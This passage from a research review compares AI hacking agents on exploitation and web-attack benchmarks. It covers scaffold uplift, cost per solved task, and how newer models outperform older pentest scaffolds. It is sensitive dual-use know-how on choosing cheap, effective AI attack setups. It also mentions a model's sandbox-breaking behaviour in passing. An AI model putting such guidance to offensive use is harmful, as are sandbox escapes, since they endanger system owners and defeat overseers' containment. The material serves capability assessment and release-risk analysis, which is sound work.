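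More time mostly helped the stronger model. In separate six-hour runs, Mythos Preview went from 127 successes after two hours to 204 at the end, while Opus 4.6 went from 15 to 16. AISI had seen a similar pattern with large token budgets.

ExploitGym doesn't show how much a specialised scaffold would add, because no model ran in more than one scaffold. Wang and colleagues think exploitation tools might raise the scores. A specialised scaffold might also reduce some failures. Opus 4.7 often stopped early after deciding that a flaw was unexploitable, and Kang and colleagues had got large gains by making agents continue. Sometimes the agent would have been right to stop, though, since the benchmark's creators told Epoch AI that only about 60–70% of the flaws allow this kind of attack.

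### Autumn 2026

Newer models have far exceeded these results. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Claude Opus 5 on ExploitGym and several other exploitation tests. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in November, Mythos 5.2 rediscovered 89.6% of 1,829 published flaws in Anthropic's own benchmark, while Claude Opus 5.5 with its safeguards off rediscovered 81.3%, so Mythos 5.2 missed 44% fewer. The article also quotes a Mozilla engineer as saying that Mythos 5.2 had roughly doubled the discovery results of Mythos 5.1 in scans of Firefox. It gives no scaffold or budget for either comparison, so changes in scaffold or budget could explain some of the improvement.

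OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. It scored 100% on ExploitBench, a set of flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, but only 39.0% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) classes Astra's hacking ability as "Critical", the company's highest level. OpenAI defines this level as being able to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access", so the rating assumes the model has more than its own abilities to work with.

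Astra's 42.4% isn't directly comparable to the results from May. In the May test, by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5.5 exploited 120 of the 898 flaws (13.4%), but OpenAI reported 25.95% for the same model, according to Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*. A longer time limit, a better scaffold or a looser definition of success could explain the difference. Counting every flag GPT-5.5 captured in the May test would raise its score to 23.4%, but 90 of those 210 flags came from attacks on flaws other than the intended one.

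## Mid-2026: ordinary coding agents as the baseline

In the April tests by Peng and colleagues, two ordinary coding agents beat most of the scaffolds made for hacking, but the tests covered only 22 of the 104 XBOW tasks. In *Baselines Before Architecture*, published in July, Dhakal and colleagues ran unmodified coding agents on all 104. They made four comparisons: between coding agents, between prompts, between a coding agent and specialised scaffolds, and between models.

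### Why a coding agent is a fair control

A coding agent writes and edits software. It lets the model read files, run commands and see the output, which is most of what an attack on a small web application requires. It has no attack planner, hacking roles or exploit library. If a specialised scaffold beats it with the same model, its hacking features are a plausible reason.

A weak control can make a specialised scaffold look much better than it is. Deng and colleagues compared PentestGPT v2 with a plain agent that dropped the oldest part of its history when its context window filled up. The plain agent scored 54% on XBOW, 31 points below PentestGPT v2. Codex with the same model, GPT-5.2, averaged 79.8%. An ordinary coding agent therefore closed most of the 31-point gap, although differences in budget and settings may account for some of the difference between the two controls.

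Even an ordinary coding agent contains a lot of scaffolding. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (Mayoral-Vilches, Balassone and colleagues, 2026) compared a minimal agent of 1,344 lines of code with established scaffolds, including Claude Code and Codex, that had 293,000 to 600,000 lines. So if a specialised scaffold barely beats Codex, its hacking features add little, but scaffolding in general may still add a lot.

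### Fourteen passes through the benchmark

Dhakal and colleagues first ran Codex, OpenCode and Pi with GPT-5, giving each the same access to the targets and a $0.75 spending limit per task. They then used Codex, the best of the three, to test two security prompts and two newer models. They ran each combination through the benchmark twice, for a total of 1,456 attempts.

| Agent and model | First pass (of 104) | Second pass | Solved at least once | Cost per pass | Tokens per pass |
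|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5 | 70 | 70 | 81 | $27.71 | 92 million |
| OpenCode, GPT-5 | 57 | 54 | 67 | $11.93 | 48 million |
| Pi, GPT-5 | 58 | 46 | 65 | $12.00 | 34 million |
| Codex, GPT-5, detailed task prompt | 64 | 58 | 68 | $32.81 | 103 million |
| Codex, GPT-5, whole-system prompt | 60 | 68 | 75 | $32.28 | 102 million |
| Codex, GPT-5.2 | 84 | 82 | 92 | $50.49 | 145 million |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 96 | 96 | 99 | $69.53 | 51 million |

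On the first pass with GPT-5, Codex solved 13 more tasks than OpenCode and 12 more than Pi. Gaps this large would be unlikely if the agents were equally good (p = 0.015 and p = 0.023). Codex also cost about 2.3 times as much, mainly because the other two stopped sooner on tasks they failed. Two passes with OpenCode solved 67 tasks for about $24, close to the 70 that Codex solved in one pass for $28. Much of Codex's lead may therefore come from running longer before stopping.

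Ordinary coding agents differ on other tests too. In *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code and OpenCode, both running Claude Sonnet 4.6, on exploiting flaws in the Linux and Windows kernels. They switched off each agent's built-in command line, file editor and web search and gave both the same outside tools. Claude Code succeeded in 31 of 90 attempts and OpenCode in 20, so the rest of the scaffold evidently matters too. Outside hacking, *EverydayBench* (2026) tested agents running GPT-5.6 Luna on 77 everyday digital tasks. Codex passed 32.5% and Pi 20.8%.

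Dhakal and colleagues used only OpenAI models, which may have favoured Codex, OpenAI's own agent. *kw-bench* (2026) found that Codex's editing and search tools are built for the format that OpenAI's models use, and another model in its tests couldn't call them at all. But when Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Codex with alias2-mini, which isn't an OpenAI model, it solved as many Cybench tasks as Claude Code did, at a third of the cost.

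### Security prompts lowered the score

Giving a coding agent instructions about hacking can make it worse at hacking. Dhakal and colleagues gave Codex a detailed prompt for each task and, separately, a security prompt that covered the whole system. The average score fell from 67.3% with the default prompt to 58.7% with the task prompts and 61.5% with the security prompt, and each pass cost about $5 more.

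With the whole-system prompt, the model made 31% more tool calls but solved fewer tasks. The evidence that the prompt did harm is weak, though, because its second pass was nearly as good as the default. The detailed prompt did worse on both passes, and its two passes together solved fewer tasks than a single default pass.

Prompts can still help a great deal when they supply a missing fact, as one added sentence did for Gemini 1.5 Flash in Project Naptime. These two prompts apparently supplied nothing that GPT-5 in Codex was missing, but they are only two examples, and a different prompt might have helped.

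### The architecture residual

Dhakal and colleagues did not run any specialised scaffolds themselves. To calculate each architecture residual, they took a published score and subtracted the average single-pass score of Codex with the closest available model:

| Specialised scaffold | Model | Published score | Codex average | Residual | Codex, solved at least once in two passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
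| MAPTA | GPT-5 | 76.9% | 67.3% | +9.6 points | 77.9% |
| PentestGPT v2 | GPT-5.2 | 85.0% | 79.8% | +5.2 points | 88.5% |

The residual may reflect more than scaffold uplift, because the two scores come from different studies. These may differ in the model's reasoning settings, the budget, the repairs to the benchmark and the information given to the agent. Dhakal and colleagues suggest treating a residual of up to 5 points as a practical tie and one of 5 to 15 points as a sign that the specialised design may help. PentestGPT v2's residual is just above the range for a tie.

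In the last column, Codex slightly outperforms both specialised scaffolds, but only because it has had two attempts at each task.

### How much of the residual could be luck?

We can estimate how much a single pass's score varies by chance from the number of tasks that Codex solved on only one of its two passes. If an agent solves a task with probability p on each pass, its result on that task has variance p(1 − p), and two passes disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), twice the variance. The variances add across tasks, so the variance of a pass's score is about half the number of tasks on which the two passes disagreed.

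GPT-5 solved 22 tasks in only one of the two passes. That gives a variance of about 11 in the number of tasks solved per pass, and a standard deviation of about 3.3 tasks (3.2 percentage points). It was therefore partly a coincidence that GPT-5 solved exactly 70 tasks in both passes.

MAPTA solved 80 tasks, ten more than Codex's average. If MAPTA's score is about as noisy as Codex's, the difference between one MAPTA run and the average of two Codex passes has a standard deviation of √(11 + 5.5), or about 4.1 tasks. The ten-task gap is about 2.5 times that, so it is probably not just luck. Its size is very uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 17 percentage points.

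The PentestGPT v2 residual is much weaker evidence. The system's published score of 85% was the best of three trials, while the Codex score was an average. Deng and colleagues also report an average of 83% across the three trials, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. Using that average reduces the residual from 5.2 points to 3.2, which is a tie by Dhakal and colleagues' standard.

Codex flipped on 18 tasks with GPT-5.2, so its score was slightly less noisy than with GPT-5. Combining the noise in both averages gives a standard error of about 2.5 points for the 3.2-point difference. PentestGPT v2 may well be better than Codex on these tasks, but this comparison can't rule out that they are equally good.

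The same method suggests that the detailed security prompt hurt Codex's performance. Codex's average fell by nine tasks with that prompt, about three times the standard error. It fell by six tasks with the whole-system prompt, less than twice the standard error.

Two passes are too few to estimate precisely how much results vary between runs. When Jang and colleagues ran Codex with GPT-5.4 five more times, it solved between 8 and 13 of 25 Linux tasks per run, even though for each task it had a program that triggered the flaw.

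### What MAPTA's ten extra tasks measure

David and Gervais report a single run of MAPTA on the benchmark, so the 80 tasks it solved aren't a best-of-several result. But MAPTA ran as a single agent on these tasks, so the residual difference is between two single agents with similar general tools, and teamwork can't explain it. It is also smaller than the difference between Codex and OpenCode.

GPT-5's reasoning setting may explain part of the gap between the two agents. MAPTA ran the model at high effort, and Dhakal and colleagues note that the effort and budget settings were unequal. On CyberGym, raising GPT-5's reasoning effort from minimal to high nearly tripled its score, though the two agents' settings probably differed by less than that. MAPTA also received a description of each task, which occasionally contained a hint about the flaw. A fair rerun would give both agents the same descriptions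 and settings.

MAPTA did better than Codex with GPT-5 on some types of vulnerability and worse on others. It solved 11 of the 13 tasks involving server-side template injection, in which a website runs an attacker's input as part of the code that builds a page, while Codex averaged 6.5. On 23 tasks involving cross-site scripting, in which the attacker's code runs in another user's browser, MAPTA solved 13 and Codex averaged 16.5. The groups are small, but the results suggest that the two agents had different strengths, and that an attacker might gain more from running both than the residual implies.

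### Separating a newer model from its larger budget

Replacing the model inside Codex made a larger difference than either residual. The average score rose from 67.3% with GPT-5 to 79.8% with GPT-5.2 and 92.3% with GPT-5.5. The spending limit also rose, from $0.75 per task to $1.50 and then $5.00, which may explain some of the improvement.

GPT-5.5 solved 89 tasks within GPT-5's limit, but how much of the gain this leaves to the model depends on how we read the count:

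- If it refers to a single pass, GPT-5.5 solved 19 more tasks than GPT-5 within the old limit, and the larger limit added the other 7.
- If it includes tasks solved on either pass, the comparison is with GPT-5's 81 tasks. The newer model then accounts for 8 of the 18 additional tasks, and the other 10 needed more than $0.75.

The budget limit rose nearly sevenfold in dollars but only by about half in tokens, because GPT-5.5 cost about 4.5 times as much per token as GPT-5 in these runs. At those average prices, $0.75 bought about 2.5 million tokens of GPT-5, and $5.00 bought about 3.7 million tokens of GPT-5.5.

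GPT-5.5 also used 44% fewer tokens per pass than GPT-5 and solved 26 more tasks. Its median run took 54 seconds, compared with 165 for GPT-5. The larger limit may have helped on a few difficult tasks, but more computation overall can't explain the improvement, most of which seems to come from the model.

This is less clear for GPT-5.2, which used 57% more tokens than GPT-5. Its spending limit was also imprecise, because the software that stopped the runs used placeholder prices. Some of its 12.5-point gain could come from being allowed to work longer.

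Newer models may also have an advantage because the tasks are public. Each run used random flags, so a model couldn't have memorized the answer, but it could have learned how a task works. David and Gervais found no solutions online in 2025, then published their own evaluation results. Prior knowledge is less of a problem for the residuals, since each compares results from nearly the same model. Prior knowledge could inflate the gain from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5, and measuring by how much would require new or altered tasks.

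Plain Codex with GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher than PentestGPT v2's best published result, which was 91% with Claude Opus 4.5. This is little evidence about PentestGPT v2's design, which might do even better with GPT-5.5. But it shows that an attacker using an ordinary coding agent could outperform a specialised scaffold from a few months earlier by switching to a newer model.

### Older specialised scaffolds fell behind

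In the same GPT-5 tests by Deng and colleagues, the five hacking scaffolds built for earlier models solved between 40% and 49% of the XBOW tasks, less than the ordinary coding agents averaged. Codex averaged 67.3%, 18 points more than the best of the older scaffolds. OpenCode and Pi averaged 53% and 50%, although Pi's weaker pass fell within the older scaffolds' range.

The two studies' reporting favours the older systems, whose scores are the best of three trials, while the coding agents' scores are averages. Broken targets are also unlikely to explain the older systems' low scores, because PentestGPT v2 later solved up to 91% of the same benchmark.

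Other differences may favour Codex. Deng and colleagues ran the older systems with default settings and the systems' own ways of calling tools, and they acknowledge that the original developers might have got better results. The older systems may also have had fewer chances to succeed at each task. In Deng and colleagues' later tests, the older systems typically made about 16 model calls per XBOW task, while Codex with GPT-5 averaged 24 tool calls, although model calls and tool calls aren't quite the same measure.

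We therefore can't treat the 18 points as a measure of how much the older scaffolds hurt GPT-5's performance. Their rules and summaries, designed for weaker models, may have hindered the model, or the scaffolds may have stopped too early. Either way, an attacker who chose one of them over Codex would probably have done worse.

Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues at Alias Robotics, which makes a hacking framework called CAI, got a similar result when they ran the same model in CAI and in ordinary coding agents. On 33 Cybench tasks, Claude Code and Codex each solved 15 and CAI solved 7. CAI had a 100-turn limit and a cost cap that the others lacked, and it ran 386 commands in total, compared with 3,437 for Codex. It cost $104 per solved task, slightly less than Codex's $114. The experiment doesn't show how CAI would have done with equal limits, but its hacking features did not make up for doing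 less work.

### What specialised scaffolds still offer

MAPTA was cheaper than Codex with GPT-5. It spent $21.38 on the whole benchmark, or $0.27 per solved task including the cost of failures, compared with $0.40 for Codex. OpenCode was cheaper than both, at $0.21 per solved task, but it solved only about 55 tasks per pass.

Codex can catch up with MAPTA by retrying, but this costs more. An attacker could run Codex once on every task and then retry only the 34 failures. At Codex's average costs for successes and failures, solving 81 tasks this way would cost about $41, nearly twice what MAPTA spent to solve 80. A scaffold that succeeds more often on the first attempt has an even larger advantage when the target allows no retries.

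Some of the possible savings come from stopping failing attempts early, which has little to do with hacking. Only a third of Codex's attempts with GPT-5 failed, but those failures accounted for about 62% of its spending. MAPTA's failures had a median cost of $0.357, compared with $0.073 for its successes. David and Gervais suggest stopping after about 40 tool calls, $0.30 or five minutes. Anyone could add a similar rule to a coding agent, although it would also stop some attempts that would have succeeded later.

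PentestGPT v2 also appears to cost less per task than Codex with GPT-5.2, with a median of $0.18 against a mean of $0.49. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because a few long failures can raise a mean considerably. MAPTA's mean cost was 1.8 times its median. If the same ratio held for PentestGPT v2, its mean would be about $0.32, still a third less than Codex's.

The scaffold in *AWE* (2026) cuts costs much further. It solved 51.9% of the XBOW tasks for $7.73, using about 1.1 million tokens, compared with MAPTA's 55 million. Its score was close to those of OpenCode and Pi with GPT-5, and it cost about a third less. AWE used a different model, so its design may not explain the whole saving. A scaffold with narrow, ready-made attacks may suit someone who wants to scan many websites cheaply and can accept missing about half the flaws.

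Specialised scaffolds may help more on longer attacks, which Dhakal and colleagues did not test. They suggest that keeping track of passwords, abandoning weak leads and checking results could all be useful there. PentestGPT v2 compromised twice as many GOAD machines as its plain baseline, but that was the same weak baseline used on XBOW, so some of that lead might disappear if Codex were the baseline instead.

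## Late 2026: does the scaffold's contribution shrink as models improve?

By mid-2026, an ordinary coding agent could nearly match the best specialised scaffolds on short web tasks when it ran the same model. At least three hypotheses would explain this, and they lead to different expectations about future models:

- **Fading:** Better models do for themselves what scaffolds used to do for them. Uplift should then shrink everywhere, including on tasks that the newer models often fail.
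- **Persistence:** Uplift shrinks on any given test as models master it, but returns on harder tasks. A strong model should then gain little from a scaffold on short tasks and much more on long ones.
- **Shift to cost:** A good model eventually succeeds in almost any scaffold, but some scaffolds make it spend far more. Success rates should then converge while costs stay apart.

A shift to cost could happen alongside either fading or persistence. The contribution of some features could also fade while that of others persists, as Deng and colleagues' division into temporary and lasting features implies.

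A scaffold's uplift can appear to shrink as models improve because scores can't exceed 100%. A scaffold that always fixes a quarter of a model's failures adds 15 percentage points for a model that solves 40% of the tasks alone, but 2.5 points for one that solves 90%.

Coding scores show how much this matters. Guo and colleagues collected published results on a software-repair benchmark, where GPT-4o scored between 23.2% and 38.8% depending on the scaffold. The range for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 was only 73.2% to 77.6%. The gap shrank from 15.6 points to 4.4, but the best scaffold avoided 20% of the worst one's failures with GPT-4o and 16% with Opus. (The scores come from separate tests, and the Opus range mixes two models, so this is only a rough comparison.)

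### Written instructions for a model that already does well

Agent "skills" are packages of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that a model can read while it works. *When Skills Don't Help* (Chacko, Islam et al., 2026) re-analysed an experiment that gave a hacking agent four different amounts of this material. Every run used Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended thinking and the same tools, including a network scanner, a debugger and a decompiler. The agent attempted 15 CTF challenges three times under each condition, for a total of 180 runs.

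| Written material | Tokens | Successful runs (of 45) | Success rate | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool descriptions only | 591 | 35 | 77.8% | 20.1 minutes |
| Lessons from earlier attempts | 12,865 | 37 | 82.2% | 19.1 minutes |
| Attack templates | 17,253 | 38 | 84.4% | 18.5 minutes |
| Everything | 36,001 | 39 | 86.7% | 17.1 minutes |

The full collection added 8.9 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −6.8 to 24.6. This result is compatible with no benefit and with the 16.2 points that skills add on average in SkillsBench, a benchmark of 84 tasks from 11 fields.

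Chacko and colleagues suggest that skills added little because hacking tools already give the model feedback it can use to correct itself. A debugger returns an exact answer within seconds, and an attack either works or fails, so the model needs written advice less. If so, skills should help more when the tools return raw, unstructured output, but the experiment didn't test this.

They also acknowledge a simpler explanation, that the agent with no skills failed only ten runs and so had little room to improve. The full collection of skills cut the failures to six. If that 40% reduction is real, the skills were quite useful. Repeating the experiment on harder challenges would help decide between the two explanations, and repeating it with weaker models would show whether they gain more from the skills.

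More instructions can also mislead an agent. One part of the test required working out a secret from how long the target took to respond. The agent succeeded in two of three runs with the attack templates but only one of three with the full set of instructions. In the logs, lessons from earlier challenges appear to have pushed it towards an unsuitable technique. Three runs are too few to be conclusive, but Peng and colleagues had seen knowledge bases cause the same kind of mistake.

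### What scaffolds do for very small models

A scaffold can make an enormous difference to a weak model if the scaffold does most of the hacking itself. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) planted nine flaws of different types in a C program of about 550 lines, along with harmless uses of risky functions to confuse simple keyword searches. A pipeline built around a model with 1.2 billion parameters found all nine in about four minutes on a laptop.

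Riegler and colleagues then switched off the hand-built parts of the pipeline. The same model could no longer produce any input that triggered a flaw. It pointed to two of the nine flawed lines but named the right type of flaw for only one. Some of its test inputs contained placeholder text instead of real values.

Conventional software explains most of the gap between nine flaws and zero. Pattern searches and prepared inputs accounted for seven of the nine, and another component also found the one flaw credited to the model's own reading of the code. This resembles Incalmo's result, where small models did well because ordinary code carried out the attacks.

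The score of nine out of nine is also weak evidence of how the pipeline would do on other software, because Riegler and colleagues had revised it over five versions against these same flaws. An early version scored 100% by reading the names of the flaws in the program's comments. They tried only one size of model, so their result shows that uplift can be very large for a weak model but not how quickly it would shrink for a stronger one.

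The results are different when the scaffold leaves the hacking to the model. Nordio and Lotto (2026), in *Evaluating Context Segmentation in Locally Deployable SLMs for Cybersecurity CTF Tasks*, tested two Gemma 4 models that run in less than 6 GB of memory. A plain agent tried each InterCode-CTF task first. If it gave up, a planner proposed strategies and started a new worker with an empty history for each one. The table compares this with simply repeating the plain attempt:

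| Approach | E2B (smaller): solved | E2B: tokens per task | E4B (larger): solved | E4B: tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One plain attempt | 14% | 2,420 | 25% | 2,525 |
| Three plain attempts | 22% | 7,136 | 35% | 7,941 |
| Four plain attempts | 23% | 9,400 | 38% | 10,875 |
| Five plain attempts | 25% | 11,815 | 41% | 13,473 |
| Plain attempt, then planner | 19% | 8,031 | 39% | 8,653 |

With the smaller model, three plain attempts solved more tasks than the planner and used fewer tokens. With the larger model, the planner did about as well as four plain attempts and used 20% fewer tokens. It beat a single attempt by 14 points, but its lead over plain attempts using the same number of tokens would have been about 3 points. Nordio and Lotto report no confidence intervals, so that small advantage is uncertain. Like Naptime and HPTSA in 2024, though, the planner helped the more capable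 model more.

*Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (Wang and Huang, 2026) tested general agents, not hacking agents, using five scaffolds and four models of 0.75 to 4.7 billion parameters. The agents had to produce files for 18 tasks. Mingbird, a scaffold Wang and Huang had built for small models, had the highest average at every model size, and its statistically clear leads ranged from 7.5 to 81.9 points. With the smallest model, removing one rule that blocked repeated actions lowered Mingbird's score by 41 points. It would be risky to extend a trend from such small models to larger ones.

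Even with effects this large, Wang and Huang could not tell whether the scaffold mattered more or less as models grew. If one scaffold is unusable for every model, the gap between the best and worst scaffolds widens as the other scaffolds' scores rise. The gap narrows when the best scores approach the maximum. Adding a model from another family can also make the gap largest for mid-sized models, for reasons unrelated to size.

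### Better models in the same scaffold

Further training can transform an agent's results without any change to its scaffold. Li, W and colleagues (2026), in *Feyospace-v1*, trained three open models on coding and hacking tasks, then compared them with the original models in the same version of Claude Code. The CyberGym scores cover the full benchmark, and the last column pools Cybench, XBOW and NYU CTF Bench:

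| Starting model | CyberGym before | CyberGym after | Gain on CyberGym | Gain on CTF tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.8% | 51.3% | +41.5 points | +13.0 points |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.1% | 50.1% | +21.0 points | +11.8 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5% | 63.2% | +8.7 points | +6.7 points |

By comparison, the best of four scaffolds running GPT-4.1 on CyberGym had scored only 2.2 points higher than the worst. The training also reduced trial and error. In a sample of 200 CyberGym tasks, the weakest starting model submitted more than one candidate input on 49 tasks before training and on seven afterwards.

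These gains can't come from a better scaffold, but the training may have taught the models both how to hack and how to work inside Claude Code. Li and colleagues did not compare the models in a second scaffold. If the gains were much smaller in another scaffold, the training would have increased Claude Code's advantage over it, and uplift could grow as a model improved.

General coding practice does not reliably make a model better at CTF tasks. Two other models started from the same version of Qwen, which scored 19.7% on NYU CTF Bench. After each was trained differently, one scored 23.4% and the other 4.8%.

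### General agents: Harness-Bench and GAIA

The larger tests of whether uplift fades come from outside hacking. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) ran ten models in seven scaffolds on 274 general work tasks, such as cleaning sales data and repairing software. Each pairing of model and scaffold attempted each task once and could earn partial credit. For each model, the paper calculated the standard deviation of its average scores in the seven scaffolds.

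Models with higher average scores varied less between scaffolds (rank correlation −0.76, or −0.67 without Qwen3.8-27B, whose scores ranged from 26 to 65). This looks like evidence that the scaffold's contribution shrinks as models improve. A simple ceiling effect doesn't explain the pattern, because no model averaged more than 71 out of 100.

However, some negative correlation comes from the calculation itself, because one very bad pairing both lowers a model's average and increases its spread. Ranking the models by their best score instead of their average weakens the correlation to between −0.5 and −0.6. With only ten models, a correlation of that size is suggestive at most.

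The pattern also disappears if only fully completed tasks count. GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest model, earned full credit on 23% of tasks in one scaffold and 32% in another. For GLM-5.3, the range was 22% to 36%. Across all ten models, the size of this range had almost no relation to the average score (a rank correlation of about 0.2, calculated from the published results). Luck alone could typically produce ranges of up to about 7 points, but it is less likely to explain GLM-5.3's 13.5 points. An attack usually has to work completely to be useful, so full credit reflects hacking ability more closely than partial credit does.

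Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested more directly whether scaffolds matter less as models improve. Before collecting any data, Starace registered a prediction that the leading models would be less sensitive to the choice of scaffold. GAIA's questions require web research, reading files and several steps of reasoning. Five models attempted 139 questions, with three attempts planned for each question in each of three scaffolds: a ReAct loop; a team with a planner, an actor and a rater; and a planner followed by an executor. Of the 6,255 planned runs, 5,907 finished.

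The table gives the gap between each model's best and worst scaffold. It leaves out runs affected by a software fault in Anthropic's service:

| Model | Level 1 (53 easier questions) | Level 2 (86 harder questions) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 points | 26 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 points | 22 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 points | 28 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 points | 17 points |
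| GPT-5.5 | 4 points | 6 points |

The gap shrank steadily from Haiku to Opus on the easier questions, but not on the harder ones. There, Opus, the strongest Claude model, had the largest gap, scoring 84% with the team and 56% in the ReAct loop. If the affected runs count as failures, the team's lead for Opus falls to 14 points (95% interval 6 to 22). Scaffold effects differed between models (p < 0.0001), but not in the direction Starace had predicted.

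This supports the view that the scaffold's contribution persists, though less strongly than it first appears. The ReAct loop had a web browser, while the other two scaffolds had a search tool and a text editor. Those two scaffolds helped Opus by nearly the same amount overall, so most of its improvement over ReAct came with a change of tools and may have little to do with planning. The team's advantage over ReAct on the harder questions was also small for Gemini (5.8 points) and GPT-5.5 (1.6 points), and both intervals include zero.

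### Coding agents: harder tasks and higher bills

Coding provides a cleaner test of whether the scaffold's contribution persists, because *Beyond the Model* used the same models and scaffolds on different kinds of work. It compared OpenCode with mini-SWE-agent, a simple command-line scaffold. On 300 software repairs, OpenCode's lead shrank from about 6 points for the weakest Qwen model to 2.7 for the strongest. With DeepSeek models, the lead was small for the weakest, larger for those in the middle and almost zero for the strongest.

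On tasks that required building a whole program from scratch, the direction reversed. Weaker models did not benefit more from OpenCode than stronger ones, and only the newest could use it consistently well:

| Model | OpenCode's lead on repairs | OpenCode's lead on building programs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.7-Max | +2.7 points | +8.8 points |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.6 points | +7.3 points |

Part of the difference could come from training, since developers have focused heavily on software-repair tasks and may have trained their models on similar ones. The component tests also show that complexity alone did not help. Helpers with specific jobs, such as comparing the new program's behaviour with the original's, added 5.9 points for Qwen3.7-Max. General-purpose helpers lowered its score, and compressing its history reduced it by 4.9 points.

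In *What Does a Harness Buy?* (October 2026), Liu and Han found much smaller differences on average. They ran seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on software repairs. They also repeated runs without changing anything, to measure how much scores vary by chance. On 45 hard tasks, changing the scaffold altered the outcome of a median of 13% of tasks, the same share as rerunning the same agent. Changing the model altered 26%.

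A larger set of 445 scored tasks gave more precise estimates. For eight of the 12 comparisons between two scaffolds on one model, the 90% interval ruled out a difference of more than 5 points. Averaged over four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2.

A few pairings were exceptions. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode scored 9.2 points lower than mini-SWE-agent (90% interval 6.1 to 12.3). The model's long replies sometimes hit a length limit, and OpenCode, unlike Claude Code, did not prompt it to continue. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode scored 14 points higher than mini-SWE-agent (interval 7 to 23). Neither exception fits a steady trend with model strength.

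Costs varied more between scaffolds than success rates did. With GLM-5.3-Flash on the hard tasks, the most expensive scaffold cost 3.2 times as much as the cheapest in one run and 4.0 times as much in the next, with no detectable gain in success. Claude Code sends about 16,600 tokens of instructions and tool descriptions with every step, while mini-SWE-agent sends about 800. But with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-SWE-agent used the most tokens because it took 141 steps to Claude Code's 104.

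*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) tested two models in three scaffolds on 50 command-line tasks. Success rates differed by at most 8 percentage points between scaffolds (95% interval 0 to 18), but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, another general agent.

The 40-fold figure may partly reflect differences in how the scaffolds count tokens. If it is accurate, Goose used only about 750 tokens per turn with Qwen 3.6 Plus, which is very little for an agent that normally sends its instructions and history every turn. In Yao and colleagues' tests, OpenCode used between 0.8 and 3.7 times as many tokens per task as Goose, depending on the model.

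Scaffolds clearly affect cost, but these studies don't show that scaffolds matter less for success and more for cost as models improve. In Liu and Han's tests, the most expensive scaffold for Claude Opus 5.5, the strongest model, cost only 8% more than the cheapest. With GPT-5.6 Sol in Harness-Bench, the Nanobot scaffold cost almost three times as much as OpenClaw and earned full credit less often. Large cost differences occur with both weaker and stronger models.

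### How the findings can all be true

One possible explanation is that uplift rises and then falls as models improve on a task. A very weak model can't follow the planner's instructions or write the attack, so a planner doesn't help it. A somewhat better model can carry out the steps but loses track of them, so a planner or a good memory helps it most. A very good model finishes without help. On a longer task, the same rise and fall would happen with stronger models.

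That would explain why GPT-4 gained from HPTSA when weaker models did not, and why newer models gain little on software repairs but more when building whole programs. It would also explain some of the smaller gains, such as the modest effect of skills on a model that already solved most of its challenges. The explanation doesn't apply to scaffolds that do the hacking themselves, like the pipeline around the 1.2-billion-parameter model, because these can help even a very weak model.

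It also can't explain why the same scaffold affects models of similar strength differently. Training may be one reason. Liu and Han cite earlier work in which models trained on one scaffold's runs lost up to 29 points when moved to another, while models without that training varied far less. A scaffold could therefore seem essential only because the model was trained in it.

Models do not always do much better in their own developer's scaffold, though. On the larger set, Claude Opus 5.5 scored about 2 points higher in Claude Code than in the other two scaffolds, but on the hard tasks it did slightly worse in Claude Code than in OpenCode. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did no better in DeepSeek's own coding agent than in the others.

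The measured uplift also depends on the number of attempts. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) examined automatically optimised scaffolds, again on tasks other than hacking. Some raised the success rate on a single attempt but left the agent less able to solve harder problems over many attempts. A scaffold optimised for classifying text scored below the original on every unfamiliar dataset when each agent had 64 attempts, although it scored slightly higher on two of them with a single attempt. An attacker who can retry freely might therefore do better with a less optimised scaffold.

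### Which findings may not apply to hacking

The coding studies mostly compare one general scaffold with another. These scaffolds all let the model run commands, but none adds a library of exploits or a record of compromised machines. The small differences between Claude Code and OpenCode therefore suggest that an attacker can choose freely among good general agents, but they don't show that hacking features are useless. The small residual differences between architectures on the XBOW tasks are better evidence on whether such features help, though only for short attacks.

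Software repair also differs from attacking a network. An agent repairing software can read all the code, run tests and undo its mistakes, while an intruder has to discover the network piece by piece and may lose access if a single command is detected. Planning and memory could matter more for an intruder, but so could speed, which a complicated scaffold may reduce. Only six of Vats and Golev's 50 tasks involved security, and each scaffold solved one or two of them in 12 attempts, far too few to compare the scaffolds on security work.

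The differences between model families on GAIA are even less likely to carry over to hacking, because many of its questions depend on web search and the scaffolds had different search tools. Scaffolds should differ in cost on hacking tasks too, since one that sends more text at every step costs more per step whatever the task. The size of the difference would depend on the model and on how many steps the attack takes.

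The best hacking evidence for persistence is still PentestGPT v2's lead on GOAD, which was only two machines over a weak baseline.

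## What attackers spend on scaffolds and what public release changes

Researchers who build a hacking agent have to decide whether to publish it. How much publication would help attackers depends on how much better the agent is than what they would have used instead. Scaffold uplift doesn't measure this, because it compares the agent with whatever baseline the researchers chose.

### The counterfactual effect of a release

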